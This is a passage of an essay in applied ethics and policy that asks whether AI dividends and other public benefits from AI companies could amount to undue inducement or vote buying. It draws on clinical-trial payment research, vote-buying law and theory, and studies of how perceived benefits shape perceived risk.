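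We can test the appeal to regret on the same volunteers. A year or more afterwards, most of those interviewed were still very satisfied with the payment. One woman asked where else she would have found that much money in a month. Some may still have felt overpowered, and people may hesitate to complain to a research institute that is powerful in their district. But the volunteers also said that they wanted to help develop a vaccine and trusted the institute, and they saw malaria as an everyday illness that doctors can treat. They seem to have had a settled wish to take part. Poor people can find an offer enormously attractive and still be glad to accept it.

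Al and colleagues also object that large incentives would shift the burdens of research onto the poor. They admit that the evidence is thin. Among patients, the studies they cite do not find that payment sways the poor more than the better-off. Healthy volunteers do come mainly from poor backgrounds, and Al and colleagues infer that higher incentives would attract still more poor people. But these volunteers joined at today's rates. If $200 attracts only people who badly need it, we can infer little from that about who would join for $5,000, and more of them might be rich.

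They also have to answer the comparison with jobs, since millions of people work reluctantly for the money. They reply that joining a trial differs from a job because most work takes some skill, while a volunteer mainly lets others use her body to test something. This is not convincing, because many jobs take very little skill and it is unclear why skill should matter here. A trained miner who hates his job and stays because of his debts is no freer than an untrained volunteer in the same position.

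Their better reply is that research should demand a higher standard of voluntariness than office work does, because people have a special interest in deciding what happens to their own bodies and because medicine depends on public trust. Most people already accept something like this. Few would object to an employment contract that required a month's notice, but a contract that forbade a volunteer to leave a drug trial for a month would be outrageous. The higher standard justifies extra care with the woman who distrusts the hospital, because the hospital used her need for money instead of trying to earn her trust or accepting her refusal.

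But Al and colleagues defend the higher standard by appealing to the body and to trust in medicine, and they allow that it might be acceptable for people to go to the office reluctantly. Anyone objecting to an irresistible offer outside medicine, where accepting doesn't involve being injected, would need a different reason to hold the offer to the same standard.

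## From one person's consent to a public's acceptance

Someone who turns down a drug trial avoids the drug's risks, but turning down an AI dividend doesn't protect her from AI. An AI system could still replace her at work or help a criminal shut down her local hospital. Research ethicists developed the idea of undue inducement for people who could refuse the risk, so it needs some adjustment before anyone can apply it to a whole public.

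### What a benefit to the public can buy

Nobody can decline the risk, so no benefit can secure consent to it. A benefit can secure only support, votes or silence, which matter because they affect what governments allow. Someone who takes the dividend every year and spends it campaigning for a moratorium has not accepted the risk. For the public, an undue inducement would be a benefit that gets people to back a policy they would otherwise reject, or to stop opposing it, by leading them to judge badly or depriving them of free choice.

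A volunteer's agreement also exposes only the volunteer to the risk. In a vote, 51 people who accept a risk impose it on 49 who refused. Democracies do this constantly, and the losers usually have some reason to go along, because most of their fellow citizens thought the policy worthwhile. That reason is much weaker if the 51 voted for it to get money, and the people wronged may then be the 49, who took nothing. Neither Emanuel's four conditions nor a test of whether the recipients later felt alienated from their decision would cover the 49, because both apply only to the person who accepted the offer.

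Many of the people exposed to AI's risks would get no benefit. The Sanders dividend and the SpaceX shares are for Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at the UCL Policy Lab, asks who will fund an income for people in countries without a leading AI company if automation takes their jobs and the profits go to California or Shenzhen. She suggests a modest levy on the largest AI and cloud companies to finance an international fund that would pay the countries hit hardest. Without a fund like this, a call-centre worker in Manila is like a hospital patient who is given an experimental drug because patients in another ward agreed to take it for money.

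### No committee approves the risk first

Emanuel's defence of large payments assumes that a committee has already found a trial's risks reasonable without counting the money. Nobody does this for AI. As of late 2026, outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR test new models for dangerous abilities, but they rely on companies for access and cannot stop a release. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and can fine them if they don't, but it does not require them to get a model approved.

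The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, running its own tests on a model, fining the developer and having the model restricted or withdrawn. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The bill that Anthropic drafted for US lawmakers would let the government block certain dangerous models, which is closer to what a research committee does, but it is only a draft.

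Emanuel's conclusion does not apply to a citizen who receives an AI dividend, because no independent body has decided whether the risk she faces is reasonable. The dividend may not be an undue inducement, but its defenders need another argument to show that it isn't.

Largent and colleagues concede that if research oversight were unreliable, it would be wrong to invite people into trials at all, and questions about payment would be moot. A defender of AI dividends could similarly argue that if nobody is checking the risk, we should fix that and leave the dividend alone. But unlike trial volunteers, who have no say over whether a review committee exists, the voters who would receive the dividend also have a say over whether AI gets a strong regulator. If the money made them less interested in having one, it would be part of the reason the oversight was missing.

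A government could restore Emanuel's premise by creating an authority that could refuse or withdraw a model and had to judge its risks without counting any dividend. The authority would have a harder job than a research committee. A committee can approve a trial that would be wrong for a few unusual people, because most of them can decline. The authority would decide for both a retired couple with a pension and a 25-year-old translator, and neither could opt out. It would also have to consider people abroad. It would have no agreed estimate of the probability of human extinction and no sensible way to value the loss.

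A legislature might instead put the question to a vote and treat the result as permission. Public acceptance would then replace the committee's judgment, so it would matter a great deal whether someone had used benefits to secure that acceptance.

### Why buying votes is illegal

The federal government and all fifty states ban vote buying in US primary and general elections. Holzer (2009), in *Political Vote Buying Statutes*, reports that the bans cover payments in kind, including cigarettes and food vouchers. The bans often exempt votes that do not count as elections. Holzer finds no substantive difference between these votes and elections, and wants the exemption abolished.

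People agree more about banning vote buying than about the reasons for the ban. *Vote Buying* (Hasen, 2000) examines three. The first is equality, since the rich would buy votes and the poor would sell them. The second is efficiency, since bought votes can produce policies that cost more than they are worth. The third is inalienability, the idea that a vote is a public responsibility and so not the voter's to sell. Hasen thinks each reason rests on debatable assumptions. He recommends judging similar practices, such as campaign promises, by whether these reasons apply to them rather than by how much they look like vote buying.

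The philosopher Christopher Freiman thinks none of the reasons for banning vote selling is good enough. In *Vote Markets* (2014), he argues that people are already allowed to vote for racists, or for whoever will make them richest, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to stop them selling their votes. He discusses an example from the economist Greg Mankiw, in which three voters decide whether to fund a $9 project with a $3 tax on each of them. The project is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to Ben or Carl, so it ought to fail. But if Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote, Andy and Ben each come out $1 ahead, and Carl loses $3.

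Freiman, following the philosopher Michael Sandel, replies that Carl would lose the same $3 if Andy had persuaded Ben, and nobody would ban persuasion. This is a fair point about whether buying votes should be a crime, but Ben's vote is still no evidence that he accepts the project. In Mankiw's example, the project goes ahead even though two of the three voters think it a waste of money, whereas if Andy had persuaded Ben, two would have thought it worth building.

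### Why promising money to everyone is legal

Politicians routinely offer voters money in the form of tax cuts, pensions and subsidies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982) explains how this differs from buying votes. In 1979 Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, and his running mate promised at a televised press conference to cut commissioners' salaries. The cut would save taxpayers $36,000 over the term, or about 20 cents for each person who voted in Brown's race. They withdrew the promise four days later, after learning that it might be illegal. Brown won by 10,151 votes, his opponent sued, and a Kentucky appeals court held that the election was void because a promise to save taxpayers money was an offer of money to every voter.

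The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this without dissent. It agreed that a state may stop candidates from paying for votes with their own money. But Brown had made his promise in public, where his opponent could attack it. The savings would come from public funds, after officials had approved them in the usual way, and would go to every taxpayer, including those who had voted against him. They depended on how the majority voted, not on any one person's vote. The Court saw nothing wrong with voting for a personal benefit that came "through the normal processes of government". It declined to set a general test for harder cases.

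Sanders's bill has all of these features. The SpaceX gift is privately funded, but it is public and does not depend on anyone's vote. A harder case would be a company that promised $500 to every resident of a state if voters there rejected a moratorium on AI. That promise would also be public, open to everyone and conditional on the majority's choice, but privately funded. The Court's reasoning does not clearly settle that case.

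The philosopher Thom Brooks argues in *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises* that such distinctions matter less than the Court supposed. He accepts that buying votes and promising tax cuts work differently. Vote buyers usually pay in secret and in advance, though some hand over half a banknote or one shoe and deliver the rest if they win. A tax cut comes later and benefits the candidate's opponents too. But Brooks thinks both kinds of candidate are trying to manipulate people into putting private gain above justice. He doesn't consider tax promises innocent, but he would leave them legal because a ban would be so hard to enforce. Sandel also sees no difference in principle between paying farmers for their votes and promising them a subsidy. If anything, the subsidy seems worse to him, because taxpayers who never agreed to it have to pay.

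In *What makes vote buying wrong*, Jacoby reports a different distinction, drawn by the Stanford law professor Pamela Karlan. A candidate who has paid for a vote may feel that she owes the voter nothing more. That worry does apply to some AI benefits. A company that has handed out shares once could come to feel that it owes the public nothing more, though this is less likely with a dividend that the public's representatives can revise each year.

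### How $75 million could buy a $1.5 trillion harm

Buying votes also differs from promising benefits to all in a way that does not depend on secrecy or anyone's motives, as the arithmetic of a large election shows. Suppose an AI policy would cost each of 150 million voters $10,000 in expectation, through lost work and accidents, for a total of $1.5 trillion. Every voter knows this and, without a payment, would vote against the policy. A company that stands to profit offers $1 to anyone who votes in favour, and it can check how people voted.

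One vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the result. A self-interested voter who sells gains $1 and takes an expected loss of $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. So she sells, and just over 75 million people do the same. The policy passes, and the company spends about $75 million. Each seller ends up $9,999 worse off, and everyone else $10,000 worse off.

Each seller is paid for her own vote but suffers the harm from everyone's. A voter who cared equally about all 150 million people would multiply $1.5 trillion by the same 1-in-10-million chance to find that her vote does $150,000 of expected damage. The selfish voter sells it for $1 because almost all of that damage falls on other people. Nobody here has misjudged the risk or finds a dollar irresistible, and the sellers' interests have not really changed, since they would all still be far better off if the policy failed.

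*Buying voters* (2024), a paper in *Theoretical Economics*, uses the same rule: a voter sells if the bribe is larger than the harm multiplied by her chance of being decisive. That chance depends on what she expects others to do. If she expects a close vote, she will want much more than $1. If she expects everyone else to sell, she may as well sell, because the policy will pass anyway. In the paper's three-person example, a small bribe can therefore lead to several outcomes, including one where everybody accepts.

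A clever buyer can remove this uncertainty. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, proves that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from others can get a committee to approve something all its members oppose, at almost no cost. In an earlier version, Dal Bó (2004) describes three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it in houses. She promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss of the green area if his vote is decisive. If the other two split, a neighbour who votes yes is compensated. If they agree, his vote doesn't change the result, so he gains a penny by voting yes. All three therefore vote yes, and because no single vote is decisive in a 3–0 result, the developer pays only three pennies for their votes.

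Talking beforehand will not help the neighbours unless they can sign a binding contract, because each still does better by voting yes. But the scheme fails if the sale needs a unanimous vote, because every yes is then decisive and the developer has to compensate everybody. Medical research has a similar rule for each person, since nobody can enrol a volunteer by winning over her neighbours, but a public deciding by majority lacks that protection.

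Real elections have other protections, such as the shame many people would feel at selling their vote, which would lead them to ask for more than a dollar. But even at $50 each, 75 million votes would cost $3.75 billion, one four-hundredth of the harm. Freiman, citing Hasen, reports that votes sold for $20 to $40 when two candidates for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, bid against each other. The winning margin was 31 votes out of about 11,000, so each voter had a far better chance of deciding that race than a national one.

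A secret ballot makes a bigger difference. When the company cannot see how each person voted, it can still pay people if the policy passes, but a selfish voter will then compare the payment with the whole $10,000. Dal Bó shows that the buyer then has to compensate a majority in full to be sure of winning. The table applies this to the example.

| What the company promises | What a selfish voter compares | Cost of getting the policy passed |
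|---|---|---|
| $1 for each vote in favour | $1 with a tenth of a cent | about $75 million |
| Money to just over half the voters if the policy passes | the payment with $10,000 | about $750 billion |
| Money to every voter if the policy passes | the payment with $10,000 | about $1.5 trillion |
| Money to every voter whatever happens | nothing, as she gets the money either way | no sum is enough |

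The first row assumes that voters put their chance of being decisive at 1 in 10 million. In that row too, a company making simple payments per vote would need about $750 billion to be sure of winning, whatever voters expected of each other.

A dividend paid to everyone regardless of how they vote belongs in the last row and does not have the fault of the first. A voter who thinks an AI policy will cost her $10,000 gains nothing by supporting it. A $1,000 dividend would not persuade her even if it depended on the policy passing, as in the third row. A promise to everyone wins over selfish, well-informed voters only if it makes them better off. This seems a better reason than openness for treating such promises as ordinary politics. Brooks does not consider it when he compares his two examples, Adam's cash and Eve's tax cut.

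Brooks and Sandel are still right to worry about benefits that one group receives at another's expense. In the second row, nearly 75 million people lose $10,000 each and get nothing, even though every voter in the majority breaks even. Similarly, a dividend could fully compensate Americans for a risk while people in the Philippines bore the same risk and got nothing.

### Whether a generous benefit can be a wrong

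The simplest defence of AI dividends is that people who have to face a risk are better off with money than without it. This is true if the money doesn't change the risk. If the money makes people more willing to vote for the risk, the answer depends on how much more willing. Suppose everyone gets $1,000 whether or not a risky policy passes, and the policy would cost each of them $10,000. The dividend leaves them worse off in expectation only if it raises the policy's chance of passing by more than ten percentage points.

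Defenders can add that it is paternalistic to refuse money on other people's behalf. This is a convincing reply to a critic who wants to abolish an unconditional dividend. A research committee that cuts a fee might keep a few people out of a trial, but abolishing the dividend would leave everyone exposed to the same risk with less money, unless it also changed how they voted.

The charge of paternalism does not work against a ban on selling votes. In the example, each of the 150 million voters would sell for $1, but each would also support a law that stopped everybody from selling, because it would save them thousands of dollars. Such a law gives people something they want and could not get alone. It also protects those who would never have sold. Freiman imagines a vote seller asking what gives anyone else the authority to stop her. Part of the answer is that she would vote for the ban herself.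 Freiman also points out that widespread uninformed voting can do collective damage, yet few people want to ban it. But the obvious way to ban it would be an exam that took the vote away from those who failed, whereas a ban on selling leaves everyone with a vote.

A third defence is that AI companies already owe the public a share of their profits for using its writing and art. Repaying a debt is not an inducement, so this defence holds as long as the payment comes without conditions.

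Suppose an employer owes a welder $3,000 in wages and proposes to pay her once she drops a safety complaint. She gains $3,000 by agreeing if the comparison is with her bank balance that morning, but loses $3,000 by refusing if it is with what she has a right to. Most people would call the proposal a threat, but whether it is a threat or an offer depends on this point of comparison, which philosophers call a baseline.

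Robert Nozick made the point with a harsher case in 1969. A man who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the man usually does, but a threat compared with what he ought to do. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, the right one is the one the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

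Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher who worked on research ethics at the US National Institutes of Health, is well known for denying that payments coerce volunteers. In his slides for a 2012 talk, *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, he relies on the usual distinction between threats and offers. That distinction works for a research fee, because a researcher owes nothing to a stranger who has not yet joined the study. But Wertheimer's general theory also uses moral baselines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he allowed for several, and which one applies depends on what is in dispute. Largent and colleagues likewise consider it coercion to threaten to deprive someone of something they are entitled to.

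Nobody can defend a dividend as a debt and also make it depend on the public's agreement. If a government owed every citizen $1,000 and said it would pay only if they voted down a moratorium, it would be threatening them. None of the 2026 proposals does this. An AI company might deny that it owes anything, arguing that it was free to learn from public text. The baseline would then be no payment, and the same conditional payment would be an offer, to be judged by the arithmetic in the table.

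AI companies may owe the public a second debt, which does not depend on who wrote the training data. If companies have no right to impose a serious risk on people without their permission, the baseline is a life without that risk. A company that told the public to support AI and share the profits, or oppose it and bear the risk unpaid, would then be making a threat. Everyone imposes some risk on others without asking, for example by driving to work, but drivers need a licence and follow rules that a legislature has approved after weighing the danger. An AI company could make the same defence more easily if an independent regulator had first found its risks reasonable.

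## Experiments on whether payment distorts judgement of risk

In the example of the $1 votes, every voter knew how much harm the policy would do. Real voters may not know this, and even an AI dividend with no conditions could lead them to back a policy they would otherwise reject if it made them underestimate the danger. Most experiments on whether money makes people underestimate risk come from medicine, where researchers can offer people different amounts to join the same trial.

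Surprisingly few experiments have tested whether payment distorts judgement of risk, given how long ethicists have argued about the question. *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* (Mongelli, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) found 145 studies of cash, vouchers and similar incentives for people in trials. Only 17 looked at ethical outcomes, such as whether the money had compromised anyone's decision. The review left out phase I trials, the early safety tests in which healthy volunteers take part mainly for the money.

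### Patients offered money to join trials

In 2004 Scott Halpern, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure how willing they would be to join various imaginary drug trials. The trials differed in payment (from $100 to $2,000), risk of side effects and chance of receiving a placebo. Patients were more willing when the payment was higher and less willing when the risk was higher. The researchers tested for undue inducement by checking whether the same risk deterred patients less when the payment was larger, which would suggest that the money had stopped them attending to the risk. They found no evidence that larger payments weakened the effect of risk on patients' willingness to join.

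Bentley and Thacker (2004), in *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision*, gave students at five American pharmacy schools a recruitment notice and a consent form for an imaginary study. Each student saw one of nine combinations of three risk levels and three payment levels. Here too, higher payments made people more willing to take part but did not seem to blind them to the risks. However, pharmacy students probably read a list of side effects more carefully than most people would.

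Both studies could have missed the effect because no one was going to be paid or take a drug. A woman who is behind on her rent might assess an offer of $2,000 much less calmly if the money were real. Mongelli and colleagues report that a forthcoming update of the Cochrane review on trial recruitment, a standard summary of the evidence, excludes hypothetical trials because people may not do what they say they would.

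Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, therefore ran the test on two real trials. They randomly assigned 654 smokers to be offered nothing, $200 or $500 to join a trial of ways to quit, and 642 hospital patients to be offered nothing, $100 or $300 to join a trial of a walking programme.

| Trial | Agreed to join for nothing | Agreed for the smaller payment | Agreed for the larger payment |
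|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

The patients also rated the risk of the trial on a ten-point scale. Payment did not, in either trial, weaken the link between seeing a risk and refusing to take part. Patients offered more money did not spend significantly less time on the risk sections of the consent form, understand the trial less well, think it safer or feel more coerced. The smoking trial is better evidence, because the number who joined more than doubled when patients were offered $500. In the walking trial, the money had no detectable effect on whether people joined, so there was little chance of detecting any distortion of their judgement.

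In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, a commentary published alongside the trials, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) object that no statistical test can prove that payment has no effect. A test can only show that any effect is smaller than a margin the researchers choose. Suppose that without payment, 40% of the patients who see little risk would join, compared with 25% of those who see a lot, and that with payment, 40% of both groups would join. Under the margin used in the trials, this would be undue inducement, but it would not be if the 25% were 26%. Where to draw the line is an ethical question, and Halpern's team had no evidence to guide them.

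This is right in principle but makes little difference here. The margin was an odds ratio of 2.0, but the data ruled out anything above 1.15 in one trial and 0.99 in the other. In the same example, a ratio of 1.15 would mean that about 37% of the worried patients joined without payment instead of 40%, which few people would call a serious distortion.

Ngo and colleagues' other objection is that many ethicists define undue inducement as a change in how risky people think a trial is, whereas Halpern's team tested whether perceived risk still influenced the decision. That test could miss such a change, because a volunteer who has talked herself into thinking a trial is safe, and joins for that reason, is still responding to the risk she perceives. Halpern's team did compare the risk ratings and found no significant difference, but they had not designed the trials to rule out a small one.

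Halpern told The Hospitalist that the results should settle worries about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials". The payments are about the same size as the AI benefits proposed in 2026, most of which come to between $10 and $1,000 a person, but the risks are much less alike. A patient can picture falling in a hospital corridor and ask a nurse how often it happens, but nobody can tell her how often advanced AI leads to disaster.

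Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and white patients. The $500 may have allowed some Black patients to take time off work. Since payment did not seem to make people careless about risk, this explanation is at least as plausible as a critic's objection that the money drew a disadvantaged group into research.

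Evidence that payment encourages concealment is harder to dismiss. Bentley and Thacker's students were somewhat more willing to hide that they had broken a study's rules when the payment was higher, although payment had no significant effect on whether they would report bad reactions. To test for actual lying, Holly Fernandez Lynch and her colleagues offered people $5, $10 or $20 to complete an online survey. They told some that they would qualify only if they had recently had a flu vaccination, and others only if they had not. Comparing their answers with those of people who had no reason to lie showed that some had lied, but lying was no more common at $20 than at $5. Al and colleagues cite this result when they conclude that capping payment might not reduce deception. The test is modest, because $20 is not much money and lying about a flu vaccination puts nobody in danger.

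### High pay as a sign of danger

A large payment can also make people more wary. In *Informative inducement* (2010), Cryder, London and colleagues ran three online experiments that described potentially risky studies to people across the United States and varied the payment. Higher payments attracted more interest, but people also thought the better-paid studies were riskier. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*, people who thought a study was risky spent longer learning about it. Cynthia Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that participants were "not just jumping on board blinded by the money offer".

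This is still a distortion if the payment is unrelated to the risk, though it seems reassuring for anyone who worries about undue inducement. Payment for a trial is supposed to reflect time and inconvenience. Someone who turns down a safe trial because the $5,000 fee frightened her has misjudged it as badly as someone who joins a dangerous one because the fee excited her. Reading for longer also doesn't guarantee understanding.

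The effect is also less consistent than Cryder's results suggest. Leuker, Samartzidis and colleagues (2020), in *When money talks*, asked 1,428 people in Britain to imagine sitting on an ethics committee reviewing the first human trial of an Ebola vaccine. The trial paid its 100 volunteers £50, £1,000 or £10,000 each. Respondents estimated how many volunteers would suffer side effects, and on average the size of the payment made no clear difference to their estimates.

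The amount did make a difference among the 27% of respondents who considered £10,000 less ethical than £1,000. They expected about 18 volunteers in 100 to have side effects at £1,000 and 24 at £10,000. Leuker and colleagues conclude that this group used high pay as a cue to risk. But the half of the sample who preferred the higher payment expected 22 or 23 at either level, so the suspicious group was more optimistic than them at £1,000 and about equally optimistic at £10,000. The suspicious group was also more numerate and better educated on average. Their estimates of severe side effects, which matter most, did not clearly change with the payment.

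Some real volunteers reason in the same way. For *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 healthy people taking part in drug trials at seven American clinics. Nearly half had household incomes below $25,000. One, whom they call Harry, said, "The more they pay you, presumably the riskier it is." His view has some basis, because longer trials pay more and usually involve more doses of the drug.

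Such a rule does not always keep people away. Sherrie, another volunteer, believed that her study could cause cancer, strokes and heart attacks, and said that the clinic was paying her $4,000 for a reason, but she joined anyway. Colton, who had been in 20 studies, refused to have a needle put into his spine for $3,000 because he feared paralysis. Oscar was tempted by a similar study after his cousin bought a car with the $8,000 it paid, but changed his mind after walking past a man recovering from the procedure who, for a moment, looked dead to him. These people had strong views about which risks they would take for money, though some of those views were medically dubious. But Fisher and colleagues interviewed only people who had enrolled in a trial, so they would not have met anyone whom high pay had scared off completely.

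Whether an AI dividend would make people wary probably depends on why they think they are getting it. The obvious explanation for a $10,000 fee is that the clinic could not find volunteers for less. If a dividend rises and falls with AI companies' profits, the obvious explanation for a large one is that profits were high. A one-off gift announced a week before a vote on AI regulation would look much more suspicious.

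### Students paid to eat insects

The most thorough test of undue inducement so far is *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024), by Sandro Ambuehl, an economist at the University of Zurich. In his first experiment, he offered 671 students at three American universities either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms, silkworm pupae and mole crickets. He told them both amounts and explained that chance had decided which one they were offered, so the payment could not serve as a warning, although it had in Cryder's experiments.

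The students made their decisions after getting a short description of the insects. Before deciding, 400 of them also had to choose between two six-minute videos, one about why they might want to eat insects and one about why they might not. The other 271 had no videos. After deciding, the students were given the insects in containers and had to look at, touch and smell them. They then stated the least they would accept to eat each kind. If a student had agreed to eat a cricket for $30 and now wanted $45, Ambuehl counted that as a $15 loss. He counted a refusal as zero.

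| | Offered $3 | Offered $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the encouraging video | 81.2% | 88.7% |
| Agreed to eat the insects, in the group with videos | 38% | 71% |
| Agreed to eat the insects, in the group without videos | 36% | 59% |
| Choices that left the student worse off, in the group with videos | about 20% | just under 10% |

Critics of large payments were right that students offered more money were more likely to look for encouragement. It is less certain that the encouragement led them to accept. Raising the payment increased acceptance by 33 percentage points in the group with videos and by 23 points in the group without, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

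Students offered $30 also made fewer bad decisions. Only 38% of the $3 offers were accepted, and roughly half of those acceptances turned out to be mistakes, compared with about one in seven at $30. This is because a student who finds a mole cricket much more disgusting than expected is more likely to still think eating it was worth $30 than $3. Five students, all offered $30, refused to eat an insect they had agreed to eat and forfeited $20 of their attendance fee. A critic would expect this pattern, but five people out of 671 are too few to support much of a conclusion.

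The finding that higher pay reduced losses relies on the prices that students named after handling the insects. The $30 offer and the videos might have influenced those prices. The offer could have done so through anchoring, for example, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. Ambuehl therefore recalculated everyone's losses using the prices named by students who had been offered $3 and had seen no video. He matched the groups by rank, so that the most reluctant student in one group was assigned the price named by the most reluctant student in the other, and so on down. On these figures, raising the payment to $30 increased losses as well as gains.

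The right calculation depends partly on what the encouraging video did. If watching it really made a student mind eating crickets less, the price she named afterwards correctly measures how bad eating one was for her. If she was only keeping up the optimism that had led her to accept, the recalculated losses are closer to the truth. The experiment does not distinguish between these cases, so it does not establish that higher pay does no harm.

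### When a cap on payment would help

Ambuehl's case against caps can hold even if higher pay is harmful. A cap that allows the $3 offer and forbids the $30 one is good policy only if the regulator cares enough more about a dollar lost than a dollar gained to forbid $30, but not so much more that she would forbid $3 as well. The table converts Ambuehl's estimates into the number of gained dollars that one lost dollar has to be worth.

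| How losses are measured | Forbid $30 if a lost dollar counts for at least | Allow $3 if a lost dollar counts for at most |
|---|---|---|
| Prices the students named | 10.8 | 0.22 |
| Recalculated prices | 4.0 | 0 |
| Recalculated prices, corrected for careless answers | 1.6 | 0 |

No weight satisfies both conditions in any row. In the last row, the least favourable to high pay, a regulator who counted losses double would forbid the $30 offer. But she would also forbid the $3 offer, which does so little good that she could allow it only if she ignored losses altogether. Someone who is very worried about losses should therefore ban the activity rather than lower the payment, which would leave people with the same insects and less money.

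This result is strong but narrow. Ambuehl compared only two payments, so he cannot say whether $30 would be a sensible cap if the alternative were $3,000. He also judged the offers only by their outcomes. A student who enjoyed her $30 but never understood what she had agreed to would count as a success, though a bioethicist might say her consent was invalid. Ambuehl acknowledges that autonomy and consent need separate study.

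### Gambling with an adviser

The second experiment used money instead of insects, which made it possible to specify exactly what a sensible person should believe. Each participant had €110 and could accept a payment of €20, €30, €70 or €80 in return for a 50% risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisers, both of which had some information about whether the loss would happen. The Bold Adviser always recommended accepting when no loss was coming, and half the time when one was. The Cautious Adviser always recommended refusing when a loss was coming, and half the time when one was not.

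The published sample size of 406 is a little misleading, because only 58 people played for these stakes. The other 348 played a version in which they could lose €6.

When the payment was €70 or €80, participants chose the Bold Adviser 47% of the time, compared with 30% when it was €20 or €30. This pattern can be rational, though it looks like wishful thinking. The table shows the average gain or loss from following each adviser in the version of the game where participants keep the payment even if they lose the €100.

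| Payment | Following the Cautious Adviser | Following the Bold Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | gains €5 | loses €10 |
| €80 | gains €20 | gains €35 |

At €20, a bad gamble costs her €80 and a missed opportunity costs only €20, so she needs an adviser who will steer her away from bad gambles. At €80, a bad gamble costs her only €20, but she misses out on €80 each time the Cautious Adviser talks her out of a safe one. Similarly, someone offered $5,000 for a drug trial may sensibly look for reasons to join, because she has more to lose by wrongly saying no. Evidence that well-paid volunteers seek out good news therefore doesn't show that the money has impaired their judgement.

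Some of the behaviour was not rational, however. Ambuehl also asked participants how likely the gamble was to succeed. Their estimates should average 50% whichever adviser they choose, because a good adviser sorts the safe gambles from the dangerous ones without changing how many there are. The average was 48.9% at the lower payments but 56.6% at €70 and €80. This is the clearest sign of distorted risk judgement in any of the payment experiments. It comes from only 58 people, but they were playing for real money and each made many decisions.

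To test whether participants' optimism had hurt them, Ambuehl later offered them lotteries with the same odds and prizes as their earlier gambles, but with the correct odds stated. Suppose a woman had taken a gamble on the Bold Adviser's recommendation, which meant it had a two-in-three chance of success. If she would now pay €15 to avoid the matching lottery, taking the gamble was a €15 mistake by her own standards. This measure is fairer than the one in the insect experiment because bad luck does not count as a mistake.

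Mistakes made up just under 20% of decisions at the lower payments and slightly more at the higher ones, where the gains were much larger. Again, whatever weight was given to losses, Ambuehl's estimates never favoured allowing €20 but forbidding €80. The evidence was weaker in the version where people forfeited the payment if they lost the €100. That result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so a cap might conceivably have been the best policy.

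The €6 version tested conditions that seem more likely to cause mistakes. In one, participants were paid at once but would not suffer any loss for three months. In others, the risk of loss was 20% or 80% instead of 50%. Some of these changes led to more mistakes, but higher pay did not make the mistakes much worse. In a separate experiment, participants could search through a large amount of information, and those offered more money put more effort into finding out whether they should accept.

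The delay is relevant to AI because a dividend would arrive every year, while the worst harms might be decades away or never come. But a delay of three months and a sum of €6 only weakly resemble those conditions. The participants also knew the exact odds and had to pass a test on the rules before playing, whereas a voter thinking about AI has no correct figure to work from and can much more easily believe what suits her.

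### Benefits that come from the technology itself

Psychologists who study how people judge technologies have found a much stronger connection between benefits and perceived risk. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who think a technology or activity is very beneficial tend to think it is not very risky. In reality, though, risk and benefit probably go together, because people soon give up things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic found that the connection between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how much people liked or disliked the technology or activity. Psychologists now call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from an overall feeling instead of working them out separately.

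In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson gave students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Students who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to rate its risks lower, even though the text did not mention risks. Texts about high risks made the benefits seem smaller. In a separate experiment, the link between high perceived benefits and low perceived risks was stronger when people had to answer quickly, which fits the idea that they were relying on a feeling.

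Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples in 2022 and again found that people's judgements of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions for all three technologies. Unlike in the original experiment, people who read that the benefits were low did not rate the risks any higher. But reading that the benefits were high still made the risks seem lower, which is the result that matters for AI dividends.

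Reading about cheap electricity can make nuclear power look safer, but an offer of $500 does not make a trial look safer. The most likely explanation is that cheap electricity is a reason to like nuclear power itself, while the fee comes from the people running the trial and is not a benefit of the drug. If volunteers infer anything about the drug from the fee, it is that the researchers had to pay people to take it. Volunteers also have a consent form that lists the risks. The texts praising nuclear power that Finucane's students read did not discuss its risks, so the students had to rely on their general impression.

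An AI dividend is partly a side payment and partly a benefit of the technology. If the Sanders fund sent everyone $1,000 a year, the money would show that AI was very profitable, and people might come to like AI more and worry about it less. They could also treat the money like a suspiciously large fee and ask what the companies wanted. A free year of ChatGPT, by contrast, is a benefit of the technology itself, so it would probably work much like the texts about nuclear power. Anthropic's $50 million for San Francisco is closer to a side payment. Bores's dividend would start only once AI had put people out of work, so each payment would remind people of that harm.

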